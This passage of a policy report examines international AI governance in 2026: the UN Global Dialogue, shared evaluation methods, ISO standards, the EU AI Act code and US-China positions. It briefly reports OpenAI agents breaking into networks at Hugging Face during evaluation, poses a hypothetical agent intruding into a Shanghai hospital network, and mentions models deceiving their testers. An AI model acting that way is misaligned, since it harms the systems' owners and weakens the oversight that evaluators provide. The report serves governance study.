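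Safety frameworks received more attention, but only in general terms. Rebecca Finlay, the session's other co-chair and head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, said that people too often develop these frameworks without enough evidence. She called for a shared minimum baseline that builds on existing commitments. She and Bogantes Zamora then together listed 15 conclusions, which covered topics including independent testing and incident reporting, but not risk thresholds.

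Thresholds are also missing from the areas of agreement in the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four: AI's promise for development if countries weigh it against the risks, the need to close divides in resources and skills, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for international cooperation. None of them mentions frontier models or how to test them. The first Dialogue therefore made no measurable progress on thresholds, although Guterres had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them, as Finlay recalled.

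The most tangible product of the two days was an expanded online catalogue of the UN's AI work. It should help governments find training and advice, and also shows how poorly the UN coordinates that work. A UNESCO official told the closing plenary that only 87 of 623 capacity-building initiatives involved more than one UN body.

### Is a forum for talking worth having?

The main argument for the Dialogue is that most countries had little say in other AI initiatives. In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven leading initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries and 44 of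 the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western European and similar states. Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven initiatives.

Speakers sometimes overstate what the figure of 118 countries shows. Bogantes Zamora said in Geneva that 118 countries were not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions, but the original count covered only formal participation up to May 2024 and excluded UN and regional initiatives. The count reflected real exclusion, but it is out of date because membership of some initiatives has grown. Japan's delegation said that about 70 countries and regions now support the Hiroshima Process.

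Leaving countries out also weakens safety. Speakers of languages with little digital data, for instance, are well placed to find the weaker safeguards that the Panel described. A company can also move its work to a country that has weak oversight and has never joined the discussion. The advisory body added that regular meetings can build relationships between rival governments before a crisis. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the forum as a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are narrowing.

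The meeting's format is also open to criticism. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned that the meeting must not become two days of scripted national statements, but much of it consisted of prepared speeches. On one safety panel, five experts shared 25 minutes, and the moderator cut off a member of the Scientific Panel before she could say which countries and groups suffered most from fragmented rules. The organisers did try to make the meeting less formal by asking participants to discuss their priorities with a stranger for four minutes and hand them in on sticky notes.

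Some UN leaders have low expectations of global agreement. Stokel-Walker quotes Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, as saying that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

Despite low expectations, the Dialogue can still help countries that want compatible rules but use different words, which is the problem Costa Rica's proposal addresses. It is much less likely to persuade a developer to delay a profitable model. The best test of the Geneva meeting is therefore whether anyone carries out the Costa Rican plan, which has a deadline and does not need a treaty. Nobody in the safety session volunteered to lead the work. In August, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) urged coalitions of governments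 to take it up and suggested that Britain could gather support for it among middle powers.

### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The new co-chairs have to find common understandings among governments in time for the Compact review in September 2027, but the first co-chairs noted in their summary that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

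The centre wants the co-chairs to use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" when they plan the consultations and the Dialogue itself. In its January guidance, it had also recommended treating the first two Dialogues as one process. Governments would use the months between them to continue discussions, build on areas of agreement and prepare more structured contributions.

For example, the co-chairs could start with the Panel's finding that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification. The Panel cannot recommend a remedy, but the co-chairs could ask every government whether developers should publish their thresholds and let independent evaluators check them. If enough governments said yes, a standards committee would have a political reason to begin work on a common format. The co-chairs would still learn where the disagreement lay if governments said no.

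The timetable makes this difficult. The Panel's next annual report is due at the May meeting, so earlier consultations will have to rely on the preliminary report and the shorter briefs. After May, only about four months remain before the review. The work also falls on small teams. At the close in Geneva, Tammsaar thanked three colleagues who had worked on the first Dialogue for 249 days, and their successors have to negotiate as well as organise a conference. Agreement on shared terms and incident reports looks feasible in that time, but to agree on risk thresholds, governments would probably need to start before they arrive in New York.

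## How an international standard could bind the developer of a frontier model

Even if the governments that meet in New York agree on a risk threshold, no developer would have to respect it on the strength of that agreement alone. Someone would first have to devise a test that shows when a model has reached the threshold, and a standards body would have to write that test into a standard. A law or contract would then have to make the standard compulsory, and somebody competent would have to check the result.

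Tracing one example requirement shows how much of this exists in late 2026. The example would require a developer to test, before releasing a model, whether it can break into a company's computer network without human help, and to withhold the model if it can. A biological version would require testing whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen.

### Step 1: an agreed measurement

Government institutes have done much of the work on shared testing methods. Ten of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later changed its name to reflect a narrower focus on the science of evaluation.

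The American institute hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, according to the US standards agency NIST (2026). *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the British member, the AI Security Institute, lists eight points of agreement and five open questions. The points of agreement are mostly about good practice, such as stating a test's purpose in advance, describing the test well enough for others to repeat it, and reporting how uncertain the result is.

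One open question is whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. For the hacking test, the theory might be that a criminal gang with one stolen password uses the model to reach a hospital's patient records. Without such a theory, it is hard to know whether a score of 40% on a set of hacking exercises is alarming. Members also disagreed on how flexible a template for reporting results should be.

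The network completed its first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), in July. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers, and takes an evaluator through the work in order:

- Define exactly which ability the test should measure, and what it leaves out.
- Choose questions that are neither too easy nor too hard to separate the models, and check whether a model may have seen them in training.
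- Score every model in the same way, and compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgements.
- Adjust the prompts and settings to bring out what the model can do, and record each change.

The last item, which evaluators call capability elicitation, matters a great deal when testing for dangerous abilities. A tester who gives a model one attempt and no tools may conclude that it can't break into a network, when it could with ten attempts and a code editor.

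The guidance covers neither version of the example requirement. Testing whether a model can break into a network means testing an agent, and the guidance excludes tests of agents, as well as attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The biological version needs a human uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only, say, an internet search. The guidance excludes these studies too, along with the interpretation of results, which a developer would need to decide whether to hold a model back.

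The guidance is meant for new outside evaluators, who will probably start with automated tests, and it refers them to other sources on testing agents. The members have some shared experience of testing agents, which is harder. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise on agents that covered cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an earlier joint exercise that compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members planned to work on further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

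The same post reports progress on secrecy, one of the obstacles to a public test. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold data sets on cyberattacks or weapons. A standard could likewise have a published procedure and a secret set of target networks that changes each year.

Developers do similar work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. It publishes papers on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Members have run these tests on unreleased models, which few outsiders can do, so a standards committee would need their help. But the Forum's papers don't oblige members to run any particular test.

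Agreement on method doesn't guarantee that a test predicts much. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, draws on the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that current techniques often fail to anticipate how models perform in the real world. For example, a practice network may lack the security staff who would be watching a real company's network. As of late 2026, evaluators in different countries largely agree on how to run a simple test carefully, but they have not agreed on a hacking test for agents or on the result at which a developer should stop.

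### Step 2: a written standard

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has considered at least two projects relevant to the example. The more promising is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a Singaporean proposal on how to test generative AI. It would cover benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The proposal was on the agenda at the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore, which more than 250 experts attended.

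W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) traces the proposal to Singapore's testing tools, including a starter kit for companies that build applications on language models. A standard developed from these tools could make red-teaming much more consistent, but it is less likely to cover how to isolate an agent that is trying to break out of a test network.

The other project, ISO/IEC 26200, was to cover the evaluation and ethical governance of large language models. The scope given in the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP 26200* excludes "proprietary language models" and concentrates on open ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so the standard would have excluded the models most relevant here. Voting on the proposal closed on 9 December 2025. By late January, the institute's *ISO/IEC PWI 26200* showed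 that the project had returned to an earlier stage as a preliminary work item. The proposal most likely didn't win enough support for drafting to start.

ITU has standards for evaluating foundation models, but those found in the catalogue search mainly cover how well a model performs. IEEE's best-known AI standards deal with ethical design and transparency. For example, IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a process for engineers to identify ethical concerns as they design a system. None of these standards would give a developer a method for running the hacking test.

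Companies have instead adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. An annex lists 38 controls, such as assessing a system's effects on people. The company decides which it needs and justifies any it leaves out. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between.

If a developer runs the hacking test, a 42001 auditor would ask who is responsible for it, whether the developer recorded the results, and what it did about them. The auditor wouldn't repeat the test or decide whether it was hard enough. If the developer's policy allowed it to release a model that broke into two practice networks out of ten, and the right manager had signed the form, the auditor could find nothing wrong. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think-tank on transatlantic policy, points out that a certificate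 doesn't guarantee that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude.

It does show that an outsider has looked at how the company manages AI risk, and several developers of frontier models have sought one.

| Company | What the certificate or system covers |
|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Its AI management system; certified in August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system; announced in January 2025 |
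| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models |

The details come from the companies and, for Alibaba, from the China Quality Certification Centre's *CQC Issued the First Artificial Intelligence Management System Certificate to Alibaba Cloud* (2024). Anthropic (2025) called its certificate "independent validation" of its framework for managing risk. Microsoft named two products, which leaves out much of its AI work. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes a broad scope that includes models. But the product-by-product list in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) omits ISO/IEC 42001, so customers can't use it to check which products the certificate covers. CEPA also names Amazon's cloud business and IBM among the certificate holders, but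 not Meta or xAI.

### Step 3: time

An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, though a committee can choose a schedule of 18 or 24 months for a project.

| Stage | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee explores an idea | Up to three years |
| Proposal | Participating countries vote on starting the project | Three months |
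| Drafting and committee work | Experts write drafts and answer comments | Most of the remaining time |
| Enquiry | All ISO members vote and comment | Three months |
| Approval | A final yes-or-no vote | Two months |
| Publication | Editors prepare the text | A few weeks |

Developers release models much faster than ISO writes standards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, roughly one every three months. At that pace, it would release about a dozen models in the time ISO takes to write one standard. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and two updates to it by mid-December.

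Even definitions have taken years to standardize. ISO and IEC published their main AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. An amendment that adds generative AI was still a draft in autumn 2025, when Slovenia's public consultation on it closed, according to iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025* (2025). Over Britain's objection, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) also supported a nine-month extension for a standard that classifies AI methods and capabilities, moving its publication to April 2027.

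Standards committees can work faster under pressure. The European standards bodies were so late with standards for the EU's AI Act that they adopted exceptional measures in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. ISO and IEC can also publish technical specifications, which are quicker to produce and need approval only from the committee's own members.

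A standard that covered only how to run and report the hacking test could still be useful after this delay, because its rules for choosing fresh exercises and setting the number of attempts would also apply to newer models. Another organisation would have to keep the exercises current, and the government institutes are the obvious candidates.

### Step 4: legal or commercial force

#### European law

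The EU can already fine a developer that neglects the example requirement, although it doesn't prescribe a particular test. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The serious risks include cyberattacks and chemical and biological incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

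European law usually fills in the details of such duties with harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write one, reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to show that it broke the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the standards bodies can adopt an international standard in full, under an arrangement with ISO called the Vienna Agreement. A hacking test from ISO could therefore enter European law with little rewriting.

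This route is not yet open for frontier models. The harmonised standards in preparation cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) gives 12 July 2026 as the adoption date of EN 18286, the first European standard designed for the Act. The Commission had asked for it because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the law. For general-purpose models, the Commission wanted to gain experience with a code of practice before asking for standards. Bertuzzi's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (2025) reported that, as a result, developers may have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

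The code is therefore the closest thing to a binding frontier standard. Its drafters needed only eleven months, according to *The GPAI Code of Practice* by interface, a European think-tank. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the law. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

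That chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, comes much closer to the hacking test than ISO/IEC 42001 does. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must match their testing effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model, and must limit the chance that the model deceives its testers. If criminals could give the model tools and many attempts, the developer has to do the same in its tests. But signatories decide how much risk they will accept, so the code does not set the level at which a model is too good at hacking.

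The code's requirements can also change as research advances. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". If the government institutes publish a better way to test agents, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could argue that the new method is now the state of the art. Non-binding guidance could thus gain legal weight without an ISO ballot. NAAIMES already refers readers to the code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible.

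Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

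#### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can give an international standard influence in countries that took no part in writing it. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments that regulate a product must use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules. They may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as national security. Rules that pursue such an aim and follow the standard are presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

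Peru won a case against the European Union under Article 2.4 in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species, although an international food standard let sellers use the name for Peru's species too, with a qualifying word. If ISO had a hacking test and Brazil made it compulsory, an American developer would find it hard to challenge the rule as disguised protectionism.

The WTO rule applies only once a government has decided to regulate, so it can't force a government to act. It is also limited to goods, whereas developers mostly sell access to frontier models as an online service, and WTO rules on services are looser about standards. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, so governments that lose a case have been able to stall the ruling by appealing.

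Trade law could even work against safety. If the international test were weak, a developer's government could cite it to challenge a country that demanded a stricter one. That country could reply that the weak test was ineffective, but it would have to defend its stricter test. Safety advocates therefore have reason to care about the quality of an ISO test even if they expect their own government to demand more.

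#### Customers, insurers and the developers themselves

A government can also use a standard when it buys AI. Without any new law, a health ministry could refuse to buy a model whose developer hadn't run the hacking test. This would give developers a reason to test the versions they sell to the ministry, but not necessarily a stronger model they sell elsewhere or use internally.

Corporate customers have similar power. CEPA argues that the 42001 certificate reassures corporate buyers, which helps explain why it spread without a law requiring it. But buyers care most about harm to themselves, such as leaked data or wrong answers. A bank that buys a chatbot has little commercial reason to ask whether the same model could help someone attack a hospital.

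Insurers could require a developer to be certified as meeting the standard before they cover it, or charge certified developers less. This works well for factory boilers, because insurers have long records of which boilers have exploded. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, and the worst losses could be more than an insurer can pay.

Developers might also bind themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new authority would set standards for testing before release and for reporting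 incidents.

Such a body could probably agree on a hacking test faster than ISO, because its members have the models and the testers. Stan adds that the companies first wanted federal oversight, a plan that stalled when a draft executive order lacked support within the Trump administration. FINRA works under a government regulator and can expel a firm from the business. The developers have not said what their authority could do to a member that ignored it. The authority's standards would also be unlikely to count as international at the WTO, because WTO members expect international standards to come from bodies open to all of them.

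### Step 5: checking

Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue the certificates. They work under requirements that ISO and IEC set in 2025 in a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman, which certified Anthropic. CEPA reports that Britain's national accreditation service approved its first certifier for 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026. BSI describes another of its accreditations as relevant in markets including the United States, China and Japan.

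This system already works across borders, including between countries that agree on little else about AI. It checks whether auditors understand management systems, but auditors who do may still lack what they would need to check a hacking test: security specialists, an isolated network and access to the model before its release, preferably in a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

The EU code comes closer to the right kind of check. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, with access that can include the model's internal workings and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also summarises two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable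 efforts. Few organisations can run the hacking test on a frontier model, so developers may often have reason to use the second exception.

Evaluators' independence is as hard to secure as their skill. After the heads of several leading developers called for outside evaluators inside their companies, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The conditions would bar a developer from owning an evaluator, doing other significant business with it or paying it according to its findings. Evaluators would control what they publish and disclose how much access they had.

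OpenAI published its own list the same month, naming four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for how they should work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible if a report would show criminals how to get past a safeguard, but if the company can release the model in the meantime, the public learns of the problem too late. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of assessment could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people.

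No accreditation scheme yet certifies that an organisation can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The planned industry authority would certify outside auditors, but developers would be approving the people who check them. Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing laboratories, to approve laboratories for particular test methods. They could approve laboratories for the hacking test once evaluators had agreed on a method. Until then, the government institutes and a few private evaluators are the most credible checkers because of their records.

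Checking just before release may also be too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. An agent that can break into a network might do so during evaluation, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The requirement would have to apply before the developer gives the model tools and internet access, whether or not the developer intends to sell the model.

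### Reaching companies through law, or too slow to matter

Supporters of UN coordination can argue that it needs no enforcement powers, because governments have them. Standards bodies would write the test, the EU or Brazil would put it into law, and a developer that wanted to sell there would have to comply. This argument is stronger than it was in 2024 because the EU, a large market, can now restrict a frontier model, and it has an arrangement for adopting ISO standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU code may indicate the norms that will shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide.

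But the EU needed rules for frontier models quickly, so it had experts write a code in under a year rather than wait for the international standards bodies. Even for management systems, which ISO/IEC 42001 already covered, the Commission asked for another standard. This supports the opposing view that consensus takes so long and has to satisfy so many members that the resulting standard constrains nobody. ISO/IEC 42001 fits that description fairly well, since a company can choose its own controls.

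The second view is right about existing standards, but a general document can still be useful once a law refers to it. The EU code is also general in places and relies on the "state of the art" for detail. An international standard could supply some of that detail, such as how many attempts to give a model, which tools to include and what to report. Developers and governments can agree on these technical choices without agreeing on how much risk to accept. Governments would still set the risk threshold, or companies would if governments didn't.

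If the Commission's delay pushes harmonised standards for general-purpose models to 2030 or later, SC 42 has time to finish a test method for agents first, even if the work takes three years. The Commission would have a reason to adopt it, since Europe prefers international standards where they fit its law. Somebody would have to propose the project by about 2027 and bring in the institutes that know how to run the tests. The British institute intends its work on best practice to inform formal standards later, although it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

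The UN could play a more direct role by getting evaluators from China and the NAAIMES members to work on the same test. China and the United States both take part in SC 42, but only the United States belongs to NAAIMES, whose members have much of the practical knowledge. A test that Chinese developers did not help shape could still become European law, but it would be less likely to be used in China.

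## The United States, China and the forums outside the UN

Even an excellent test for AI agents, written jointly by evaluators from the United States and China, would achieve little if their governments didn't want developers to use it. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, and so is most of the hardware. According to Scientific Panel figures quoted by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%.

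A government can order a company on its own territory to withdraw a model, as the Trump administration did in June 2026 with an embargo on Anthropic's latest models. Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, criticised the embargo in a separate article as damaging to American hopes of exporting AI. The EU can keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop a developer from training the model in the United States or China and using it internally.

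Rivalry makes the US and Chinese governments reluctant to restrict their own developers. If the United States required three months of testing before each release, Chinese companies would have three months to catch up, and Chinese officials can make the same argument about American companies. A rule that bound both countries would remove this concern, but only if each could be sure that the other was following it.

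### Why the United States rejects UN oversight

In September 2025, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to use an AI verification system to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role (Roll Call, *Donald Trump Addresses the 80th Session of the United Nations*, 2025). The next day, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

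A year later, on 22 September 2026, Trump repeated Kratsios's argument to the Assembly, saying that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He also announced that his government would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which he considered a more accurate name.

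Trump's main reason for rejecting international regulation of AI was economic. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said he would not stifle the growth of something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". He also said the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice and continue to lead the world in it safely and responsibly. He accepted that every major technology brings challenges, but compared warnings about AI to predictions that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years.

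The comparison with climate change is the weakest part of the speech. A failed prediction about one danger isn't evidence about another, and The New Indian Express points out that scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are changing the climate. The economic argument is more serious. Most of the UN's 193 members have no frontier developer, so they could vote for strict rules without bearing much of the cost. But those countries want a say because they would share the harm if a model helped someone start a pandemic.

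Trump's position also differs from that of some of the companies he wants to protect. Several American AI executives had recently called for a coordinated slowdown. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight. Their support makes it harder to describe oversight as something that foreigners want to impose on American industry. It doesn't prove that oversight is wise, because established companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet.

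### American work on tests and standards

The United States remains active in the technical bodies. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which directed officials to use the country's position in standards bodies to promote innovation and counter "authoritarian influence". According to the plan, Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for face recognition and surveillance. American officials therefore have a political reason to attend the committees, although their government opposes UN oversight.

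The US government also has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Few other institutions have access to unreleased models from so many developers, so CAISI's staff would be valuable to any committee writing an international test.

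A presidential order of June 2026 may make CAISI less important. It sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and gives NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether this access will connect to CAISI's evaluations. If the security agencies do most of the testing, they will probably publish less about their methods than NIST would, and American experts will have less they can share with ISO.

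The United States is also building coalitions outside the UN. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Another American initiative, Pax Silica, is meant to secure supplies of chips and minerals and has 24 signatories. Costa Rica and El Salvador joined in the same month, shortly before their representatives took leading roles at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The EU has also joined. Many governments evidently see no contradiction between working with Washington on supply chains and through the UN on rules.

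### China's support for the UN and its own organisation

Unlike the United States, China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, as its ambassador said in Geneva. China can win more support at the UN than in a group of rich democracies, and it has presented itself as a representative of developing countries.

The United States and China disagree about where countries should discuss AI, but neither has accepted an international limit on its own frontier models. Before the Assembly's September 2026 meetings, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. The New Indian Express reported that neither the United States nor China signed the call.

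Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). It will be an independent organisation of governments with its headquarters in Shanghai, guided by the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI development in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction".

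These aims are broad enough to include almost any work on AI. China Daily does not mention any role in writing standards, any duties for developers or any way to check models. The organisation could still influence standards indirectly. If it trained regulators from its member countries to use a particular test, those countries might later support that test in ISO or ITU, where their votes count as much as those of larger countries.

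China has led the drafting of 78 international AI standards, in areas such as data governance and human-computer interaction, according to *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026), a report on the Guangdong news site 南方网. This number is a better measure of China's effort in the standards committees than of its control, because other countries can still amend the drafts and vote on them.

The two subject areas in the Chinese report also have little to do with frontier safety. A rule for keeping records of training data may help a company find errors, but it won't show whether a model can break into a network. China's project to turn ITU's benchmark for foundation models into a shared test system could matter more. The Chinese institute leading the project has invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and expertise.

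China's foreign ministry says the new organisation puts multilateralism into practice and reflects what developing countries want, including a fairer share of AI's benefits. China's planning agency gave the offer some substance by releasing an action plan for AI cooperation at the Shanghai conference where the new organisation was a main topic. The plan covers eight areas, including computing and security. Guterres attended the signing and spoke with Foreign Minister Wang Yi afterwards, so the UN's leadership did not treat the organisation as an enemy.

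Critics see China's efforts as an attempt to gain influence. Tanner and colleagues say China aims to create an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. The United States raised a similar concern about authoritarian influence when it opposed the list of Panel members. China could want both to help other countries and to gain influence, since training another country's regulators may do both. One useful sign of its intentions will be whether the Shanghai organisation sends its technical proposals to ISO and ITU, where China's rivals can amend them, or adopts its own rules among its members.

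### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Three days after Trump's speech, the White House announced that the United States and China would talk regularly about AI and warn each other about serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal left out American export controls on chips, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The omission probably made agreement easier, because the controls are among the most contentious issues between the two countries.

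*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement, which are almost identical. Both include a channel for incidents, but the American text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, while the Chinese text calls it an AI dialogue. The difference seems to have caused no trouble so far, but if the two sides can't agree on the technology's name, they may also find it hard to agree on the technical terms in an alert.

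Neither government has said what would count as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As of 17 November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

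Suppose an AI agent that an American developer is testing breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. A quick warning could help the hospital disconnect the affected computers, and would make Beijing less likely to mistake the intrusion for a deliberate American attack. But the developer would first have to notice the break-in and tell its own government. Officials in Washington would then have to decide whether it was serious enough to report, knowing that the warning would reveal an American company's failure.

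People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is useful, but AI incidents are harder to verify than missile launches. Radar and satellites could detect a launch, so each side had some means of checking what the other told it, whereas often only the developer can see what an AI agent has done, at least at first. The channel will therefore work only as well as each country's system for getting incident reports from its companies.

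The dialogue may be more useful for standards than the channel. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. China doesn't belong to the network of government testing institutes, so this could be a rare chance for Chinese and American evaluators to compare methods. They could start with simple questions, such as how many attempts to give an agent at each task. They would probably share less about the techniques that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, because sharing those would also reveal what the model can do.

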